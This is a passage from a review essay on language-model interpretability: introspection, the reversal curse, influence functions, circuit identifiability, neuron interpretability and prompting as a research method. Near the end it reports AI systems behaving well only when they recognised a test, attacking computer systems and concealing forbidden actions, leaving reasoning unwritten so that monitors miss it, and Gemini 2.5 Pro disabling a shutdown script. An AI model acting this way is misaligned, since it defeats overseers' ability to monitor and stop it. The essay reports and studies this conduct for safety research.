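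Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, but Lindsey's results suggest that those models can partly separate the two sources. When a concept was injected while Opus 4.1 processed a sentence, the model could often copy the sentence correctly and, when asked about its thoughts instead, name the concept. Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state as a state, rather than reacting to it. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the earlier set-ups on many open models and found the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers with access to the strongest models now have to show that theirs are different.

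Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain an answer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply to a prompt where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, the model called the reply an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's hidden states before that reply, the model said the word was intentional, which was false because it had never chosen the word. Its explanation therefore depended on earlier hidden states and not only on the text.

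### When a self-report is worth having

There is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would answer a given prompt with an odd or even number. Each model did better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing a study of grammar in which models' stated judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

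Singh and colleagues found that some successful self-reports don't require information about the model's internal processing. In one earlier study, models had predicted how strongly they would favour a fact from their training, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Simple classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this as well as the models did, or better.

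The same comparison works for explanations of a question. Researchers can show the question and answer to a different model and ask it to explain them. If it gives the same explanation, the first model's explanation isn't evidence that it has access to its own states. The explanation could still be right, as a well-informed bystander's guess could be.

A self-report is most useful when it identifies something researchers can change. The model that gave "America" as the Bluesmobile's maker might report that it read the prompt as asking for a country of origin. That hypothesis is specific and takes little effort to get, and researchers could test it with clearer examples in the prompt or with activation patching. "I carried the 1" is much less useful to someone who can't look inside the model, because the school method and the one Haiku used give the same answer. A model's failure to mention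 a word is also poor evidence that the word had no effect.

The timing of the request also matters. If a model states its reading before it answers, that statement becomes part of the input and can influence the answer. This may be a good way to get a reliable answer to an ambiguous question, but it doesn't show how the model would have read the question otherwise. If the model explains its reading afterwards, its answer is already part of the input, and it may give whatever reading best fits that answer. Researchers can reduce both problems by collecting the answer and the explanation in separate conversations, then using the explanation to predict which rewordings will change the answer.

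## How training shapes the reading of a question

Anthropic's researchers suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. A trace of its features can't confirm this, because it shows only what the trained model does, not how it learned to do it. To study how a model learned something, researchers change the training data, estimate which existing documents mattered, or compare the model at different stages of training.

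### Facts learned in one direction

The clearest experiments teach a model something new. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset.) They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact. For half of the test facts the description always came before the name, and for the other half the name always came first. They then asked questions in both orders:

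| Order in training | Right, same order | Right, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the model had seen only the name first in training, it was about as likely to answer the reversed question with a random name as with the correct one. Adding other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences are reversible, didn't help. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem concerns facts stored in the weights.

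A question and its reversal depend on the same fact, but they have different answers, so one isn't a rewording of the other. A model could understand the reversed question perfectly and still be unable to retrieve the answer. In that case, the order of words in the training text determines which questions the model can answer.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who her son was. This is weaker evidence about training order, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid revealing personal information, although Llama-1 models without such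 training showed the same pattern.

### Why the reversed question fails

A standard language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence with A before B trains the model to predict B from A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A from B.

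Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out the consequences for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. Given a person $s$ and a relation $r$, its score for the answer $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y \mid s, r) = \tfrac12\,(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r})$$

where $W_{y,s}$ is the weight from $s$ to $y$. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises $W_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$. The question about Bob's wife depends on $W_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$, which is a separate weight. Ma and colleagues prove that training only on husbands leaves the model with equal scores for all the possible wives.

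They also found a surprisingly cheap remedy, which is to add sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about marriages, but they change which solution training finds. Among the weights that fit the data, gradient descent in this model favours those with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). A simplified case with one couple shows why that helps. Rows are answers and columns are the people asked about, with Alice first:

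$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The training sentences fix the three 1s, and $x$ is the missing weight from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if $x = 0$ but only 2 if $x = 1$. Training favors the smaller norm, so it fills in the missing weight. The proof assumes that the vectors for "wife of" and "husband of" are exact opposites, which is unlikely in a real model. Still, the added sentences raised a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%.

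In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that these failures come mostly from word order, not from failing to learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. Some of the text said that A is the father of B but never that B is A's son. Asking who A's son is requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order, and in the best training conditions the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse when the question began with B, though training on both orders reduced the failure.

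The way a model represents names may matter too. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave each person a single embedding instead of a name made of tokens. After seeing other facts in both directions, standard transformers learned to reverse new ones, usually ranking the right answer at or near the top. Wang and Sun suggest that ordinary names cause two problems. The model represents a person it reads about in early layers and a person it is about to name in late layers, and it may not connect the two. Names that share tokens also interfere with each other during learning. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the neuron activations that produce them, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

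$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

Because of the second term, learning about one person also shifts the vector for the other whenever their names activate the same neurons. In a modified architecture that could otherwise learn reversal, performance fell as more people shared a first or last name.

### Fixing the behaviour without merging the facts

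Some training methods hide words and have the model predict them from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. BERT-Large, an older model built for such training, reached 86%. Both scores fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so the models apparently needed practice at producing that name.

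Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that a model that answers in both directions stores a single fact that either question can reach. The internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Given the difference between two states, a linear probe couldn't reliably tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to that fact and certain others. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries. However, some distance is unavoidable because the two states are about to produce different names, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection. The result is also a reason for caution about reworded questions, since training a model on more wordings could make its answers consistent without giving the wordings a shared mechanism.

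Prediction order may not be the only cause of reversal failure. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens in any order, so they should be less vulnerable to it. Zhu and colleagues found no reversal failure in their models, but *DiffER* (2026) reports that performance collapses on questions such as "Whose parent is B?" It attributes this partly to training data that favour one direction and partly to how the model reconstructs names, piece by piece.

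### Whether current models still show it

More data alone may not solve the reversal curse, because a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts remain rare however much text developers collect.

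The gap is now much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the original passage up to that point, then asked about the facts it could supply. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did better with the original order. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

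The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the association in both directions but can't always recall it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the options include the answer. A model can check each option in the direction it learned, without recalling the association in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall performance on two sets of phrasings, so gains and losses can cancel, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the flips that Faghih and colleagues found.

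### Estimating which documents mattered

For a model that already exists, influence functions estimate how removing one training document would change an answer, without retraining the model. For a training document $z$ and an answer $z'$, the score is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how the loss on one text responds to small changes in the weights $\theta$. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the document also made the answer more likely. The Hessian, $H$, measures the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply raise that loss. A positive score predicts that the answer would have been less likely without the document.

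The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does in large models. The Hessian is also far too big to compute exactly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a measure of how the trained model would respond to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare factual questions with simple maths problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents. For each question, they looked for the answer in the 500 most influential:

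| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked lower. Documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation, for example with code for finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. This was mostly not true of factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the maths problems but required no reasoning.

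The models seem to learn a procedure from many documents but to depend more on particular documents for a fact. This may partly explain why rewording questions changed GPT-4.1's results less often on primary-school maths than on obscure facts, though the facts were also much harder for it. Ruis and colleagues didn't compare wordings of the same question. Their scores also leave out attention, because they cover only the MLP weights, and fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to answer as an assistant. Both probably matter a great deal for how a model reads a question.

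### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the sentences that influence scores rank highly are relevant. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that support certain facts, then examined the top-ranked sentences for the facts that only the full model had learned. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one.

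Some of those single mentions may have influenced the model, because frequent mentions of "France" in training make it a more likely answer to any question about countries. Others look like side effects of the scoring method, which gives high scores to very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The scores worked better for some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top ten results containing the pattern. But for reflexive pronouns the figure was at most 30%, whereas a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time.

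Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supports only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models could therefore get most of their correct answers from other text or from general tendencies, and there may be no single source document to find for such facts.

A more direct approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that matches stretches of a model's output to its training text. In one example, it traced part of a Chinese story about a little princess and her fox to the pretraining data. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage there, but not that the model would have written something else without that training text. The search also requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language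 to badly translated examples only because they had access to the model's training data.

Even a perfect influence score wouldn't explain how a document changed the model's processing. It might show that a page about Kenya made "Africa" a more likely answer, but not whether the page strengthened the link between Kenya and Africa or just made "Africa" a more common answer in general. Training on simpler data makes these changes easier to study. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trains models on text generated by explicit algorithms and looks for the structures that form inside them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that starting with such data improved later training on ordinary text.

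### Before and after post-training

Influence scores usually come from the final weights, so they don't show when during training a document mattered. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used model checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that text about science, technology and maths became more important later.

Researchers can also compare a base model with the assistant developers make from it through post-training. Kwon could decode what a sender wanted even in base models, which suggests that models learn to represent this during pretraining. By contrast, while the model was still reading, the Jacobian lens showed reactions such as concern about an overdose only if the model had been post-trained. Gemma-3-27B's base version also reported injected concepts when there were none, but the post-trained version did not.

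A difference between a base model and the assistant trained from it could come from the chat template, which may be unfamiliar to the base model, and not from a missing ability. Similar results can also mislead, because separate probes trained on the two versions can score equally well even if post-training has moved the information to a different direction. Training a probe on the base model and testing it on the assistant would show whether the direction stayed the same.

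Post-training also combines many changes, so comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which change had the effect. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by adding a single kind of training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they hadn't trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens during those conversations, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement.

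The experiment connects a known change in training to a change in hidden states, and that change to behaviour. Researchers could do the same for questions. They could train a model to state, when interrupted, how it reads an ambiguous question, then test whether its uninterrupted answers to different wordings of a question become more consistent.

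## Testing the explanations themselves

Suppose researchers trained a model in this way and found a circuit that accounted for its more consistent answers to different wordings. A different circuit might account for the improvement equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. In networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation, they found that many incompatible ones passed.

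### Several explanations for one behaviour

An invented network shows how this can happen. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and it has to output 1 only if they differ, a function known as XOR. It has four neurons:

$$h_1 = x + y, \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x+y-1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\,x-y), \quad h_4 = \max(0,\,y-x)$$

The network outputs 1 if $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is at least 1.

| $x, y$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ |
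|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, so a circuit containing only $h_1$ and $h_2$ gets every answer right, and so does one containing only $h_3$ and $h_4$. The two circuits share no neurons and work differently. One counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The other checks whether either input is on without the other.

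The labels are ambiguous too. In the circuit with $h_1$ and $h_2$, one researcher might label $h_1$ "how many inputs are on" and another "at least one input is on". Both labels predict the circuit's answer correctly, even after someone copies the value of $h_1$ or $h_2$ from one run into another.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for circuits, then worked out what the neurons in them could be computing. Many circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a given circuit had more than one consistent interpretation. They also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its variables when values were swapped between runs. They tested only two algorithms this way, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

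XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers can't rule out an explanation by testing a fifth. They can always test a language model on new prompts, which should eliminate many candidates, but the model also has far more places where a wrong explanation could happen to fit. Some competing circuits are merely incomplete. The invented network uses all four neurons, so someone who found either pair would have found half the mechanism.

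Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it. People who want to know what the model is doing would need stricter tests, or several kinds of test at once.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two models work in the same way, without needing to know what that way is. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They then built 100 transformers for each procedure. All were at least 96% accurate, so one can tell almost nothing from accuracy alone about which procedure a model uses.

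Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether the model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. It makes this comparison once from each side in each of $n$ rounds. If the model's own variant is closer $s$ times, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the model's own variant always wins, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, $s = n$ and the score is 1. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two, which agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

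However, Sun and Toneva have to know which components lie outside a language model's circuit before they can make variants of the model. They took the circuits from earlier research. If several circuits fit equally well, the variants depend on which one they started from, so the method reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Activation patching along a chosen direction has a version of this problem. Suppose two runs give different answers because of information elsewhere in the network. At the layer under study, their hidden states differ only along a direction $w$, which no later component uses. Changing the value along a perpendicular direction $u$ can change the answer, but both runs have the same value along $u$. Patching along $w$ therefore doesn't affect the answer, and patching along $u$ doesn't change the hidden state.

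Now the researchers patch along the diagonal between them, $v = (w + u)/\sqrt{2}$, where $w$ and $u$ have length one. If the two states differ by $c$ along $w$, the edit is

$$\Delta h = \big(v \cdot c\,w\big)\,v = \frac{c}{2}\,(w + u)$$

The edit adds $c/2$ along $u$, a change that neither run contained. The answer may therefore flip even though the researchers have not found where the model stores the relevant information.

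Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under that definition, and that the reported cases came from how the directions were trained and tested. The arithmetic still applies to any method that searches for the direction with the largest effect. Random edits of the same size are a poor safeguard, because a random direction usually contains very little of $u$. Splitting the direction into its parts and patching each one separately is more informative. Wei and colleagues built their request direction for countries from differences between real states instead of searching for a large effect, which makes this mistake less likely.

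Locating a fact in a model also doesn't necessarily show where to edit it. Meng and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggested that it would, because they could edit a fact in the same middle layers where they had restored it. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found almost no relationship between the layers where restoration worked best and the layers that were best to edit. This makes sense because restoration tests which states carry the fact in that run, while an edit only has to override the result, which it can do at many points along the way.

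Location may matter more for how long an edit lasts. In 2024, Guo, Syed and colleagues reported that edits aimed at the components that look up a fact were harder to undo than edits chosen by other methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that stops giving an answer may therefore still contain the fact. Similarly, the original fault may remain in a model that starts answering a reworded question correctly.

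### Sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's pivot

Sparse autoencoders were meant to turn any hidden state into a readable form. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them and tried to rebuild hidden states more accurately from fewer features. The team later concluded that it had learned little from these attempts, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful.

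The team learned more by trying to use the features. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Using features to make a model forget something worked similarly poorly. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them powerful for finding things that nobody knew to look for. For example, sparse autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset to study it directly.

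In December 2025, the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, using measurable tasks to check its progress. One reason was that nearly complete explanations still seemed a long way off, while the field's useful results had come from very incomplete ones. Another was that more capable models had begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake.

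*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes some Anthropic tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a single steering direction for that recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. More complex methods, including sparse autoencoders, did no better. The researchers could show that the recognition affected the results without knowing how the model recognised a test.

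Some critics of the change argue that nobody can predict which research will lead to a breakthrough, so demanding measurable benefits within weeks may steer people away from the most important work. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. But they expect curiosity to attract plenty of researchers to it without encouragement.

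### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey attributes it more to practical needs than to disappointment. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect it.

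The other main reason is that models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can leave more of their reasoning unwritten, which may make it harder to catch problems by reading what they write. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People monitoring such models may have to read their hidden states, even with imperfect tools.

Both teams have changed their minds about what is worth doing with the time and tools they have, but neither has shown that a complete explanation is impossible.

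### Are neurons understandable after all?

Other researchers have become more optimistic about the original aim. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained. If that's right, researchers may be able to study the network directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder as a substitute.

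Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may have started with one concept and gradually come to respond to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it responds to had nothing in common. But the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as a single function, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

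*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more testable evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the agents also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a merely plausible description.

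The 92.2% figure leaves out a "shared expert" that processes every token. Inneratom-ai calculates that the researchers kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. Inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

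These findings are compatible, because each neuron might have a clear job even though a single token depends on hundreds of thousands of them. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons, as with verb agreement, because most of them affect other predictions. Shone and Dunlap also show that a neuron can seem inconsistent if researchers look only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about a Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, since the tool is John the Ripper.

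Readable neurons aren't necessarily better tools. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. The neuron results weaken one argument for sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that researchers are close to a complete account of a model.

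### What a good explanation of one answer should do

Researchers have no list of the true causes of a model's answers to check an explanation against, but they can test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Would this change your answer?* describes a system, built by researchers working with Anthropic, that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The system runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses.

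The researchers then used the results to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also examine the hidden states of the model being studied with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and several attempts to make better use of the tools.

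The tools often produced relevant information, but they usually described a feature of the prompt and the behaviour that followed without indicating whether one caused the other. Claude could generally see both in the transcript already. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as deceiving a grader, might be easier to recognise in hidden states. The result shows why an impressive description needs to be compared with what a careful reader could have guessed, though it doesn't rule out that the tools can reveal something new. The researchers recommend treating any causal claim based on these tools as only suggestive.

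Researchers could use reworded questions to test explanations in much the same way. Suppose the explanation for the answer "America" to the Bluesmobile prompt is that the North Korean missile led the model to treat the question as one about country of origin. That explanation should predict the answers to new versions of the prompt, including some not used to develop it. Replacing the missile with Gmail should make "Dodge" more likely, while replacing it with another country's missile should not.

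The explanation should also hold up when researchers intervene on the model. Suppressing the heads that signal "country" should correct the answer without making the model much worse at questions that do ask for a country. Suppressing equally active heads with a different role should have less effect.

Even so, anyone who reads the prompt could guess that the missile was confusing. An internal explanation is worth the extra work only if it predicts something that guesses like this don't, such as which of two equally ambiguous prompts the model will get wrong. The guesses used for comparison could come from a person, another language model or a classifier given only the words.

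Finally, the explanation should say how much it leaves out. For a flip, a simple measure is the share of the change in margin that an intervention reverses:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{reworded}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{reworded}}}$$

In the example of the two names for fluid around the lungs, this was 28%, so 72% remained unexplained even though the answer flipped back. The measure can mislead, because an edit that overwhelms the model could recover 100% or more. Researchers should also report how many unrelated answers the edit changes, how often the method fails to produce any explanation, and how much a circuit varies when they repeat the search.

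### When editing the prompt is enough

Many of these checks need only new prompts. Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that careful prompting is a behavioural science and deserves the same respect as looking inside the model. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, where the goal is just to find wording that works. A scientific prompting study tests a claim that could be false by varying one thing at a time. For example, researchers found by prompting alone that an early GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet but had trouble encoding text with it.

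Holtzman and Tan also argue that sparse autoencoders address much the same problem as exploratory prompting, since both look for concepts researchers didn't know were there. But they say the autoencoders have proved unreliable. Prompting can be used on models whose weights are secret, and anyone can repeat a finding on a new model or in a new context.

The DeepMind team saw something similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model was working through a series of maths problems and had been told it would be shut down before it could finish. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This doesn't prove that confusion was the only cause, because a clear order might also override some other motive.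 But the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed, and testing it took far less work than tracing a circuit in a frontier model.

Prompting is usually the place to start to learn which words flipped an answer, but it is less useful for showing what those words changed inside the model. In the invented XOR network, both circuits give the same output for all four inputs, so no prompt could reveal that the network uses two mechanisms, and a researcher would have to look at the neurons.
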